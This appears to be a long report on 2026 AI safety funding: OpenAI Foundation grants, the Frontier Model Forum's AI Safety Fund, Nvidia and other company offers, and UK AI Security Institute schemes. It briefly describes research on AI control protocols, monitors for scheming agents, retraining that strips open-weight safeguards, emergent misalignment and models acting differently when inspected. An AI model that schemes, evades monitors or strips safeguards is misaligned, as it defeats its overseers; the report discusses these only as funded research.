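Spending rose quickly in 2026. By early December the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to a short item on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, *OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份 跻身全美最大慈善机构之列* (2026). If those figures are right, approvals reached the foundation's target for the year more than three months early. Payments lagged behind approvals, as is normal for multi-year grants. The item does not break down either figure by cause, so it does not show how much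 went to AI safety.

Known programmes account for less than half of the approvals. They include $100 million for life sciences in April, more than $125 million for health data and $50 million for a second group of community organisations. If the foundation has also approved the roughly $130 million in resilience grants it was preparing in June, the total comes to a little over $400 million. Some of the remainder may be for AI safety, but a large share could have gone to the foundation's programmes on jobs, farming and voice technology.

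Even $1 billion is about 0.6% of what the foundation owned at the end of 2025. The OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation, so it is exempt from the American rule that generally requires private foundations to distribute around 5% of their assets each year. For the OpenAI Foundation, that would be more than $8 billion. It also has practical reasons to start slowly. It had almost no grantmaking staff a year ago, its shares are hard to sell, and a new funder that spends billions in a hurry will probably waste a good deal. But the foundation's leaders believe that AI is developing much faster than earlier technologies. If they are right, a grant for alignment research in 2027 is worth far more than the same grant in 2037, and the usual reasons for preserving an endowment are weak.

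### AI resilience and model safety

Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, runs the resilience programme and set out its reasoning in *Resilience in the age of AI* in June 2026. He compares AI to electricity, which caused fires and fatal accidents when it first reached American cities. Insulated wires and circuit breakers made it safer, as did independent testing laboratories and a national electrical code. He writes that OpenAI's early staff thought the benefits of AI depended mainly on solving alignment. He now considers alignment essential but only part of the problem, because society will also need outside research, public infrastructure and new kinds of expertise.

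The comparison with electrical safety supports funding institutions as well as experiments, but it is less convincing as a guide to alignment itself. Electrical engineers could test a fuse by overloading it, but a capable model may behave differently when it is being inspected. An independent AI laboratory would therefore need scientific methods that do not yet exist for its approval to mean as much as a safety mark on a lamp.

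The programme funds work in four areas: protection against engineered pandemics, the defence of important computer systems (particularly those of organisations that cannot afford good security), the effects of AI on young people, and AI model safety. The last is the closest to the work that Coefficient and the other early donors have supported. Zaremba wants independent institutions to evaluate models, public infrastructure to check that companies deploy them safely, and further progress in alignment science. Taylor had earlier named stronger industry standards as another aim.

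This remit is broader than that of the Fast Grants, and it could fill the gap that Schmidt Sciences leaves by paying mainly for defined projects. An institution that tests models needs permanent staff, secure computers and funding that lasts more than two years. The OpenAI Foundation has the resources to pay for these at several competing institutions at once.

It is not known how much the model safety strand will receive. In June, Zaremba wrote that the foundation was working to finalise more than $130 million in resilience grants and would announce them soon. That sum covers all four areas. An equal split, which nothing public suggests, would give model safety about $33 million, roughly three times what Schmidt Sciences awarded to its first safety cohort. Manifund's best guess is that the foundation will give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, nearly twice the only published figure for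 the resilience programme.

The foundation had published no list of resilience grantees by 1 November, and none seems to have appeared since. The $130 million therefore counts as committed. Some recipients may already have signed agreements or received money, but outsiders cannot confirm any award. Manifund found no way for researchers to apply for AI safety funding. The foundation is choosing its grantees privately, as Coefficient mostly does, but Coefficient later lists many of its grants in a public database.

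The foundation has been much more open about its other grants. It began taking applications for the second community fund on 15 June 2026 and announced the 163 recipients on 1 October in *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026). Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) named some of the recipients of the health data grants when they announced the programme in *Public Data for Health*. Jacob Trefethen, who had come from Coefficient to lead the foundation's science grants, already had experience of running a large programme.

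The resilience team has fewer people to do this work. At the start of November, Manifund could find only three publicly named members, including the head of biological resilience, and the foundation was still advertising for a programme officer in AI model safety. Vacancies are a plausible reason why the foundation has published nothing about the team's grants. Recipients of biosecurity and cybersecurity grants may also want to keep some details private. But neither reason explains the complete lack of disclosure very well, since the foundation could have named a few university groups working on alignment and withheld the sensitive cases.

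### Is a developer's foundation independent?

The OpenAI Foundation does not meet the criteria for an effective-altruist funder. Its wealth comes from shares in OpenAI, a founder of the company runs its resilience programme, and its causes include local journalism and the arts. It is therefore an alternative to the movement's donors. Whether it is also independent of the AI industry is a separate question, which matters more for some kinds of research.

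The OpenAI Foundation's defenders can point out that it controls the company. A normal corporate foundation gives away whatever the company's managers allow, and they can close it in a bad year. The OpenAI Foundation owns its stake in the company and appoints the company's directors. It has a charitable mission that two state attorneys general negotiated over, and it reportedly has the final say on the company's safety decisions. On 9 September 2026, the foundation also announced the appointment to the board of Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and later founded a research nonprofit. His deep knowledge of alignment makes the board less likely to confuse serious safety work with good publicity.

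Some evidence suggests that the foundation can give money without steering its recipients. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the community grants are unrestricted, and recipients can use any company's AI tools or none. All large donors have interests, and the field's early donors also had fortunes tied to technology. If researchers accepted money only from people with no stake in the industry, the field would have far fewer laboratories.

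However, control of the company also weakens the case for independence. If the foundation has the final say on safety at OpenAI, it shares responsibility for what the company releases. If an evaluation group with a foundation grant found that a new OpenAI model was too dangerous to sell, it would be criticising a release that its own funder had approved or at least allowed. The difficulty is practical as well as formal because Taylor chairs both boards and would have to answer for the release while overseeing the grants.

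The endowment creates another conflict of interest. Based on figures for the end of 2025, a 1% fall in OpenAI's value would cost the foundation about $1.7 billion, more than it planned to give to all its causes in a year. Research that delayed an important product, or led a government to restrict it, could easily have an effect of that size. Even honest staff might find such projects less appealing than work on problems the company already wants to solve, and applicants might adjust their proposals before anyone asked them to.

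Coefficient has tried to avoid a similar conflict on a smaller scale. Manifund reports that when Coefficient invests in AI companies, it and Good Ventures by default give the resulting shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. Coefficient aims to fund AI policy work without a financial interest in the companies the policies would affect. The OpenAI Foundation cannot do the same, because its OpenAI shares are almost all it has. It could gradually sell them and invest across many industries, which would make its grants considerably more independent.

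Outside critics have raised the same problem since the restructuring. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2026) reported in January that leaders of other nonprofits and foundations were worried about the foundation's independence and accountability. A Vox article, *Is OpenAI’s new foundation a $180 billion distraction?*, describes critics who think the donations draw attention away from the foundation's other duty, supervising the company. That criticism has some force, because only the foundation can stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model, and good grants to alignment researchers would not make up for a failure to do so. But the criticism doesn't show that the grants are worthless or that researchers should refuse them.

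The risk from OpenAI's interest in the results depends largely on the subject of the research. The risk is small when a university group studies weak-to-strong generalisation, because the group can publish its code and data and other researchers can repeat the experiment. It is greater when readers have to trust the researchers' judgement, as with an evaluation of a confidential model, and greater still for policy work. Jaan Tallinn's priorities at SFF include speed limits for AI development, liability laws and off-switches, all of which could reduce OpenAI's profits. None of the OpenAI Foundation's published plans for AI safety mentions funding campaigns for such measures, and it would be surprising if the foundation became their main supporter.

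The terms of a grant can reduce these risks. If the foundation paid grants several years in advance, it would have less influence over what recipients say, and a written right to publish without approval would protect unwelcome findings. Outside reviewers could help choose projects. A public list of grantees would show whether the foundation supports people who criticise OpenAI. The foundation's good practice in the community programme is a hopeful sign, but it has not published the terms of its resilience grants.

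Some funders have decided that no such terms are enough. The Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors to support AI safety in Asia and Europe, accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. If the whole field adopted that rule, alignment laboratories would lose access to what may become their largest source of money outside effective altruism. The rule is easier to justify for a group that evaluates OpenAI's models, but such a group would still need another donor to pay its staff.

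## The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund and smaller company grants

An evaluation group that does not want to depend on OpenAI could take money from a pool that several rival developers have paid into, so that no single company controls its income. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded earlier in 2023, set up one such pool, the AI Safety Fund, that October with money from those four companies and four philanthropic donors. The fund raised just over $10 million and made two rounds of grants, but by November 2026 it had announced nothing new for almost a year. Other companies made their own offers in 2026. The largest has a stated value 25 times that of the AI Safety Fund but consists entirely of computing time.

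### Why rivals shared a fund

The philanthropic donors were Eric Schmidt, Jaan Tallinn, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which supports uses of AI for the public good. The launch statement, reproduced in AI Singapore's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2024), lists Schmidt by name, but the Forum's later pages list Schmidt Sciences instead. Those pages do not break down the total by donor, so Tallinn's share is unknown. He is the only one of the eight donors who would count as an effective altruist under the tests in the background section, and the fund as a whole falls outside the movement.

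A good test for dangerous abilities is a public good, and Schmidt Sciences argues that no company has much reason to fund such goods alone. A pooled fund lets the developers share the cost. Outsiders are also more likely to trust a test that the developer did not write for its own product.

A pooled fund can be hard to replenish, because each sponsor can use the results of the next grant whether or not it helps pay for it. The launch statement described the $10 million as "initial funding". Nearly three years later, the programme's page, Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, still listed the total as "$10 million+".

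### How the fund chose its grantees

The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit that helps organisations with different interests work together, ran the fund at first. The Forum described it as an independent administrator, and the arrangement kept the companies at some distance from funding decisions about people who would test their models.

Meridian filled the first round by invitation. In April 2024 it said the money would go to researchers developing new evaluations, benchmarks and methods of red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave (Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*). It promised to name the recipients in July. A copy of the fund's page on Granted AI, a grant-listing website, dates the first cohort to November.

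Meridian set three priorities for the later open calls: identifying serious risks from frontier models, assessing ways to deal with them, and putting those remedies into practice. Researchers from any discipline could comment on the agenda through an online form. Meridian also planned to publish the results, and an advisory committee would help it decide how else to share them.

The fund would pay only for research on deployed versions of the most advanced general-purpose models. This rule made projects easier to carry out, because outside researchers can usually use a deployed model as ordinary customers. But it ruled out testing models before their release, when a bad result could still delay the release. It also left little room for theoretical work on alignment.

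In late 2024 the fund issued several requests for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content (AI-generated text, images or sound). It received more than 100 proposals and awarded 11 grantees a total of more than $5 million. They received over $450,000 each on average, somewhat more than Schmidt Sciences gave its first safety projects. The Forum named the grantees on 11 December 2025 in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, which called the review "rigorous" but did not describe the reviewers or their criteria.

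Only four of the 11 grantees are universities. The rest are nonprofits and companies, which science foundations tend to neglect. Apollo Research is building monitors to catch scheming, in which an AI agent secretly pursues goals that its users do not share. The monitors are "black box", meaning they work from the agent's visible behaviour without access to the model's internals, which suits an outside group studying a commercial product. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit with several other funders, is measuring the gap between models' safeguards and the attackers who try to defeat them.

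Two of the university projects concern cybersecurity. The University of Illinois is assessing the risks from agents that can operate a computer, and Morgan State University is comparing how well people handle security work with and without AI tools. The University of Toronto is studying whether sanctions can keep order in groups of language models. Synthetic content was one of the four subjects of the calls, but it appears in none of the 11 project titles. The proposals on it may have been weak, or one of the broader projects may cover it.

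### Two tests of dangerous biological knowledge

Two of the fund's projects had produced results by June 2025, when the Forum described them in *Latest from the FMF*. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, created the Virology Capabilities Test to test whether a model can help someone troubleshoot a virus experiment. Its 322 expert-checked questions combine text with original photographs and microscope images. The methods involved are dual-use, since vaccine researchers need them and someone trying to make a weapon would need them too.

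The test is more informative than a quiz about viruses because it focuses on troubleshooting. Textbooks already contain the basic facts, but novices usually lack the practical judgement to see why a laboratory procedure failed. SecureBio made the questions available to companies' safety teams, regulators and academic researchers.

The company Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. It organised them by the sequence of steps an attacker would have to complete, so that a developer can see where its model would help an attacker most and strengthen the safeguards there first. In June 2025 the prompts and accompanying papers were still awaiting an information hazard review, which checks whether publishing them would help attackers.

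A shared fund is best placed to support projects like these two, because any developer can run the same test and regulators can compare the results. But such tests don't stay useful for long. Once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, a test can no longer distinguish between them, and someone has to pay for a harder one. The fund's second cohort included new projects from at least two groups that had delivered on earlier grants, SecureBio and Nemesys Insights.

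A high score on a written test also does not prove that a model makes its users more dangerous. To study that directly, the Forum and Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, funded a laboratory trial. One group of novices would attempt a biological procedure with help from a leading AI model, while a control group would have only the internet. A board of biosafety and national security experts would review the findings and decide when to release them. The sponsors therefore would not have sole control over publication, though the public might have to wait for the results.

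### How the fund faded

The Meridian Institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. The body that represents the developers now manages money intended for independent research on their products. Nothing in the second cohort suggests that the Forum avoided awkward subjects, since monitors for scheming agents and tests of hacking ability can both produce unwelcome results. But the fund wrote the calls for those proposals while Meridian was still in charge. A round that the Forum designed itself would be better evidence, though it has not announced one.

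The Forum says it will spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks", but it has not published how much is left. If the fund raised little more than $10 million, the second round left less than $5 million to cover the first cohort, running costs and any future grants. By 1 November, Manifund had found no grantees or news from 2026 and concluded that the fund appeared to be winding down. The Forum has not said that it is closing the fund, but there is no open call for researchers.

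Meridian's closure can explain a delay, but not why the sponsors added so little money when they could easily have afforded more. Technology Magazine's *AI Investment* reports that Microsoft has committed $30 billion to Britain and Google $6.8 billion, mostly for computing infrastructure and other business. Microsoft's commitment to that one country is about 3,000 times what all eight donors put into the AI Safety Fund. Companies expect a return on data centres but not on grants, so there is no reason to expect similar sums. Even so, about 0.3% of Microsoft's British commitment could have paid for a new fund of the same size every year for a decade.

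The sponsors may prefer programmes they have more influence over. OpenAI has made separate grants since 2023. Google DeepMind and Google.org joined the 2026 call on multi-agent safety, which the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* describes as a new fund. The new fund offers about as much for one subject as the AI Safety Fund raised for all its work. Google was therefore still willing to support a shared fund in 2026, but with new partners and a narrower topic.

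### The company offers of 2026

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI developer, announced the smallest of the new grants on 24 August. Each is worth up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training and adapting models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) invites work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The company had recently released two such models.

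Users can retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards. Thinking Machines wants researchers to look for safeguards that survive retraining, and to estimate how much damage a determined attacker could do with a given amount of time and data. It also suggests studying emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. These experiments consist largely of retraining models, so credits for a training service suit them well.

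Researchers applied to Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grants* by 25 September with a one-page summary and their CVs, and the lab promised a review within a week. With so short an application, a student could reasonably ask for help with a single experiment, which would be hard to justify for a grant that required a full research proposal.

Mercor, which supplies AI developers with experts to produce training data, committed $5 million on 15 September, about as much as the AI Safety Fund gave its second cohort. According to Manifund, the awards can pay for researchers' hours, conference travel and use of commercial models. They can also include time with experts from Mercor's platform. Mercor decides the size and mix of support for each project and has set no deadline. Applicants must be based in the United States or Britain, and the money goes to their institution. Small startups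 are eligible only if they "do not sell AI training data", which excludes Mercor's competitors.

Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, made by far the largest offer. In October it promised British researchers computing "valued at $250 million" over five years for work on the safety and security of AI agents. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) quoted Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as saying that "AI capability and safety must advance together".

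Most of the computing will go to the wider research community, according to Times of Oman's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026). The rest is for Imperial College London and two new laboratories, BOLD and SOFAIR. Oxford leads BOLD, which is developing systems that learn, adapt and work alongside people. University College London leads SOFAIR, which explores new open-source designs for AI. Both laboratories have broader aims than safety, so how much Nvidia's offer helps safety research will depend partly on which of their projects get the computing time.

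For now, the whole $250 million is a commitment. In mid-October, Nvidia had not yet settled which British cloud companies would supply the computing or on what terms, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). A week later, Carrillo (2026) reported in *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* that Imperial had given no details of the projects or departments that would benefit.

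### What computing credits are worth

Cash is normally worth at least as much to the recipient as computing credits with the same stated value, and often much more. A researcher can spend a $50,000 cash grant entirely on computing if the project needs it, or use some of it to hire an assistant, which credits can't pay for.

Part of the difference comes from the list price, which is what a provider charges a customer who has not negotiated. Suppose a provider lists an hour on one chip at $4, while a competitor rents out the same chip for $2.50. Credits worth $50,000 at list price buy 12,500 hours, which would cost $31,250 from the competitor. If the project needs only 5,000 hours, a researcher with a cash grant would spend $12,500 on them and the rest on something else. The unused credits may allow a larger experiment, but probably not one the researcher would have paid for.

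If the price of computing falls over five years, a pledge of $50 million a year at prevailing prices will buy more hours each year, while a pledge of a fixed number of hours, valued at 2026 prices, will be worth less each year. Until Nvidia settles its terms with the cloud companies, outsiders cannot tell which kind of pledge it has made or how many hours it will provide.

The cost to the donor can also be well below the stated value. Nvidia supplies chips to many of the cloud companies it supports, so some of what it pays them may return as sales. Dina (2026) reported in October that Nvidia had put more than $170 billion at risk to back neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. AIwire (2025) described one such deal, which requires Nvidia to buy, until 2032, any capacity that the provider CoreWeave fails to sell. A chip company with a deal like this could give researchers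 a large amount of computing at little extra cost, because it would already have to pay for the unsold capacity. There is no public evidence that CoreWeave will take part in the British scheme.

Credits have one advantage over cash when chips are scarce. Cloud companies may reserve chips for customers who sign large contracts, so a university group with money might still have to wait. Huang described demand for the neoclouds as "off the charts" in October. Credits that guarantee access could be worth more to a researcher than their list price, provided that the cloud companies don't give donated work the lowest priority.

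But computing is useful only to researchers who already have salaries. If British safety projects split their spending between pay and research costs as evenly as OpenAI's 2023 student fellowships did, $50 million of computing a year would require roughly another $50 million for salaries. Nvidia has not offered to pay these, so its donation could lead more researchers to apply to other funders for their wages.

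## Grants from the UK AI Security Institute and other governments

The British government has paid some researchers' salaries, on a modest scale, through its AI Security Institute, which has run three grant schemes for outside researchers. The largest, the Alignment Project, awarded about £27 million to 60 projects. None of its partners clearly belongs to effective altruism. In February 2026 the institute promised a second round for the summer, but by August it had dropped the plan.

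### The institute and its budget

The government founded the AI Security Institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. The institute describes itself on its website as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). That may be about to change, because by October 2026 the government was publishing the AI minister's speeches through a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. But when the institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, posted their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on 30 November, the letter's web page still placed the institute in DSIT.

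DSIT (2025) planned to give the institute £66 million in the 2025/26 financial year and £60 million in each of the next four years. The later annual amount is 9% lower before inflation, though DSIT described it as enough to maintain current operations. Over the same four years, the department's research budget was due to grow in real terms and total £58.5 billion. The institute's £240 million is about 0.4% of that total. DSIT also reserved the right to move money between programmes, so these figures could change.

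Much of this money pays for the institute's own research. In the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, AI minister Narayan (2026) said the institute had over a hundred technical staff. They test new models, often with the developers, and study subjects such as hacking, biological risks and how well chatbots can persuade people. The institute also has its own alignment team. University groups and nonprofits cannot use its core budget to hire staff, so only the grant schemes can directly replace philanthropic money. DSIT's plans do not show how much of the £60 million a year is for grants.

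### Systemic Safety Grants and the Challenge Fund

The institute's first scheme was the Systemic Safety Grants, which the government announced at the AI summit in Seoul in 2024. It funded research on how AI affects whole systems, such as financial markets, hospitals and energy grids. An AI system can do what its user wants and still contribute to a systemic problem. For example, if many investment firms relied on the same model, they might all try to sell the same shares at once. The scheme therefore drew on fields well beyond alignment, and the institute wanted researchers to work with policymakers and industry.

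The institute chose 20 projects, which were under way by the middle of 2025. According to *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026), the grants were worth up to £200,000 each and about £4 million in total. That total equals 20 grants at the maximum amount, so it may be a ceiling rather than the sum of the actual awards. Cummings also reported plans for later rounds with larger grants.

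The Challenge Fund opened on 5 March 2025 with £5 million for research on AI security, including the misuse of AI, attacks that get around a model's safeguards, and failures in critical systems. Universities and nonprofits in any country could apply for between £50,000 and £200,000, so the budget would cover between 25 and 100 projects. Applicants had to propose work that would not happen without the grant. Effective altruists ask their grantees a similar question, but a public funder has its own reason to ask, since taxpayers may otherwise pay for something a university or company would have done anyway.

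The fund was designed to be quick. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page, applicants would hear within two to four weeks whether they were shortlisted. Those who were would spend about two weeks improving their proposal with a member of the institute's research staff, then get a decision within another four weeks. The process would take eight to ten weeks, much less than the wait for Schmidt Sciences' trustworthy AI grants in 2026.

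The institute pays these grants monthly in arrears, once the recipient has reported on agreed milestones. A nonprofit that wins £180,000 for a nine-month project might spend £20,000 a month. If the institute takes a month to check the first report and pay, the nonprofit will need £40,000 of its own before any money arrives. A university can easily cover that, but a new organisation with three employees may have to borrow or ask another donor for a reserve, and that donor may well be one of the field's older funders. The institute will consider one advance payment only in exceptional cases.

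### The partners in the Alignment Project

The institute launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that the White House had called for similar funding a week earlier. Unlike the two earlier schemes, the project dealt directly with alignment, the field's central problem. Its grants could also be much larger, from £50,000 to £1 million.

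The project asked researchers to work on either of two problems. The first, called AI control, is how to stop an AI system from doing dangerous things even if it tries to, for example by having a second model check its actions before they take effect. The second is how to design systems that do not attempt dangerous things in the first place. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* divides these problems into questions for particular disciplines, so that an economist or a cognitive scientist can go straight to the relevant part. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, the institute said it had deliberately chosen areas "the AI safety community currently underrates".

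By February 2026 the project had 16 partners, including the institute itself:

| Type of partner | At the launch in July 2025 | Added by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public and research bodies | UK AI Security Institute; UK Research and Innovation (UKRI); Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA); Canadian AI Safety Institute; Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) | Australian AI Safety Institute |
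| Companies | Amazon Web Services; Anthropic | OpenAI; Microsoft |
| Philanthropic funders and investors | Schmidt Sciences; Halcyon Futures; Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF); Sympatico Ventures; Renaissance Philanthropy |

This list does not include Coefficient Giving, SFF or Longview. The tests in the background section left the status of two funders, Halcyon and AISTOF, undetermined, so some money from effective altruists could have come through them, but it seems unlikely that they contributed most of the fund. The Alignment Project shows that a government can assemble a sizeable alignment programme without effective altruism's main donors.

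The new partners helped to raise the total from £15 million to £27 million. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), nearly half of the increase and about a fifth of the total. The AI Security Institute's announcement of the awards, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, gives no figure for any other partner, so readers can't work out from it how much British taxpayers or AI companies as a group contributed. Amazon Web Services also supplied computing time. If the total counts that time at list price, the cash came to less than £27 million.

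OpenAI gave its money after reviewers had assessed the proposals. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the company promised that its grant would not influence the selection and would pay for more of the projects that had passed. Renaissance Philanthropy helped to administer the grant. This arrangement is a better safeguard against funder influence than the AI Safety Fund has had since its independent administrator closed. OpenAI also had a sensible argument for funding outsiders to pursue ideas unlike its own. Its staff work mainly on methods that can scale with today's models, and if those methods fail, other researchers will need to have already worked on the theory behind the alternatives.

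The project's general rules offered less protection than OpenAI's promise. Each partner could score applications by its own criteria, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. Restrictions on publishing could also depend on which partner funded a project. Before signing, a researcher whose work might embarrass one of the companies would want to know who was funding it and whether they would be free to publish.

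### From 800 applications to 60 grants

Researchers at universities, nonprofits and companies in any country could apply. They began with a short form, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the timetable and expected results, and 200 on the budget. The deadline was 10 September 2025, six weeks after the launch. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries.

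Staff required each proposal to pass five criteria: relevance to alignment, feasibility, novelty, whether anyone could act on the results, and whether the team could deliver them. The published timetable allowed one week for this stage, which would have meant reading about 115 forms a day. At that speed, reviewers could probably spot off-topic proposals, but they might easily have missed a good idea in an unfamiliar field.

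The institute shortlisted 101 proposals and assigned each a research sponsor, a specialist who helped the applicants improve their plan and budget. Sponsors did not sit on the panel that made the final assessment. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) gives the reason as "advocacy bias", the risk that an adviser would argue for a proposal they had helped write. A selection board made the final decisions, and 60 projects received grants.

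The overall success rate was therefore at most 7.5%. About one application in eight was shortlisted, and nearly six in ten of the shortlisted proposals were funded. The low overall rate is weak evidence of a shortage of money, because a 1,200-word form takes little time to fill in and will attract many weak ideas. The 41 shortlisted proposals that were rejected are better evidence. Funding them all at the average size of the successful grants, about £450,000, would have cost roughly £18 million. Some of them probably did not merit funding, so this is an upper estimate of what the institute could have spent on good projects from its shortlist that it rejected.

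Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project* reported that the winners came from only eight countries, although the fund was open to applicants worldwide. This may reflect where experienced researchers work, since the criteria rewarded a record of finished research.

The AI Security Institute lists Yoshua Bengio, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, Zico Kolter and Buck Shlegeris, who runs the nonprofit Redwood Research, among the outside advisers who guided the project's research priorities. Two of them had potential conflicts of interest. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the grants, and Kolter sits on the board of OpenAI, which later became a partner. The institute's rules required reviewers to consider conflicts of interest from the start, and advising on priorities is different from choosing who receives grants. There is no evidence that either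 man influenced an award.

### Terms for universities, nonprofits and companies

The Alignment Project's average grant was about $600,000 at the exchange rate OpenAI used, compared with about $370,000 for Schmidt Sciences' first safety projects. The project also covered all eligible costs, including a reasonable share of rent, administration and shared computing. A nonprofit with no other income would find this easier to manage with than Schmidt Sciences' 10% limit on overheads, though the institute again paid monthly in arrears.

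The institute recommended that projects last 6 to 24 months, but only 4 to 6 months if it was paying for them directly. Universities can take several months to hire a postdoctoral researcher, and applicants complained at a webinar that any delay would use up their research time. The institute agreed that they could include recruitment in the timetable. A grant could support a doctoral student during the project, but not for a whole four-year doctorate.

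The coalition could buy shares in a company instead of giving it a grant, which suited businesses that hoped to sell alignment tools. British subsidy law limited grants for organisations that sold goods or services, including some nonprofits. These organisations could be ineligible for a grant if they had received more than £315,000 in certain public grants over three financial years. A university doing basic research would not normally reach this limit, but a successful evaluation firm could reach it with a single project.

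The grants could not pay for lobbying or staff training. Doctoral students could not lead a project unless their university employed them. Independent researchers could apply, and the institute would usually look for an organisation to receive the money for them. These terms made the scheme somewhat more open to individuals than Schmidt Sciences' calls, but it did little for people who wanted funding to spend six months learning the field.

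### The projects and the newcomers

LawZero is using its grant to develop what it calls Scientist AI, a system meant to be safe because of how it is built. One part tracks where information on the web came from and how far to trust it. This should help the model separate facts from opinions and make it less likely to pick up bad habits from the way people talk online. Another part has two components that exchange messages in ordinary language, one proposing hypotheses and the other checking them. LawZero trains the checking component to have as little agency as possible, meaning that it should judge statements without pursuing aims of its own. A checker without aims would have no motive to deceive its users, but LawZero still has to show that training can produce such a checker.

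Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and information affect people's choices. An auction designer, for example, cannot see what bidders think an item is worth, so the designer looks for rules under which they do best by revealing it. Supervising an AI system poses a similar problem if the system knows more than its supervisor. Their project will also study how a developer could shape an AI system's behaviour by choosing what it remembers and making it forget the rest, which economists cannot do with people.

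A third project, led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, concerns the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training. Many different settings of those numbers can give good training results, and it is hard to predict which one an ordinary optimiser will reach. Silverstein and a colleague developed an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent. Its path follows a known probability distribution, so researchers can estimate in advance what kind of solution it will find. The Stanford group will test the method on larger models and try to steer training towards complicated but aligned solutions and away from simpler ones that are not aligned. The project addresses the problem that Schmidt Sciences calls underspecification, but through the mathematics of training instead of tests on the finished model.

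Stanford's department of management science and engineering described two more projects. Ben Van Roy is building a general mathematical model of how training can produce a system that poses a catastrophic risk. John Duchi leads a project on what data an AI agent would need to reflect people's honest preferences.

Most of these researchers established themselves in other subjects, as intended. The entry for *The Alignment Project* on the government's grants website invited applications from people "just beginning to explore" the field. But the institute has not published a count of recipients who were new to alignment, and the described projects are a poor sample because it chose three of them to show the range of the portfolio. Someone could make a reasonable count by checking whether the lead researcher of each of the 60 projects had published on alignment before July 2025.

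Any such newcomers are likely to be established scientists. The institute warned people changing careers that they were less likely to win a grant without evidence of finished work in a relevant field. The project was therefore better at bringing senior economists and mathematicians into alignment than at training beginners, which the LTFF used to do with grants a twentieth of the size. An established professor also has a salary and may well stay interested after the grant ends, but may drop alignment for other problems if nobody funds the next stage.

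### The second round that did not open

The government announced the awards at the AI Impact Summit in India, as Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reported in February 2026. The AI Security Institute promised there that applications for the next round would open in the summer, and in March its website still gave summer as the expected opening. But by August the institute's page *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as "unlikely", though the institute expected to run further academic grant programmes.

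The institute does not seem to have given a reason in public. The coalition may have spent its money. The £12 million that arrived after the launch could have paid for most of another round the size of the original fund, but the institute described all £27 million as awarded in the first round. A second round would therefore have needed new pledges from many of the same partners. The institute's flat core budget seems a weaker explanation, because DSIT had published that budget in October 2025, four months before the institute promised a second round.

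Staff time may also have been short. The rules suggested monthly calls between each project and its research sponsor, which is a lot of work across 60 projects for specialists who have their own research. The institute's chief scientist has also left, which could have delayed the programme. There is no direct evidence for any of these explanations, and several could be true at once.

In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute, equal to two years of its planned core budget. The Treasury said the money was for testing, research and technical standards, and did not mention grants. Some of the research could still go to outsiders, but for now it would be wrong to count any of the £120 million as grant funding. The same package included a £25 million challenge fund for AI and cybersecurity, which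 is unlikely to support work on alignment theory.

The UK government may set up a funding scheme for AI verification, which means checking developers' claims about how they built and tested a system. Such checks would matter a great deal to any agreement between companies or countries to limit AI. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government promised to give details of its support for this work in the coming months. No call for proposals seems to have followed by early December, and the institute does not appear to have opened a successor to the Alignment Project.

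The gap is already a problem for the first recipients. A six-month project that began in December 2025 was due to run out of money in June 2026, just as the expected second round failed to open. Projects at the 24-month limit would finish around the end of 2027. The earliest groups to finish could ask the institute for extra money, but it guarantees none. Otherwise they have to turn to companies, other foundations or the effective-altruist donors whom the project had managed without.

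This weakens the usual argument that governments are steadier funders than philanthropists. The British government steadily supports the institute, which has a published budget until 2030, but outside alignment researchers have had only one large funding round and are referred to a web page for updates. A future government could afford more, since the £27 million, including the partners' money, is less than 0.3% of what UKRI expects to spend in a year.

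### Canada, Australia and the United States

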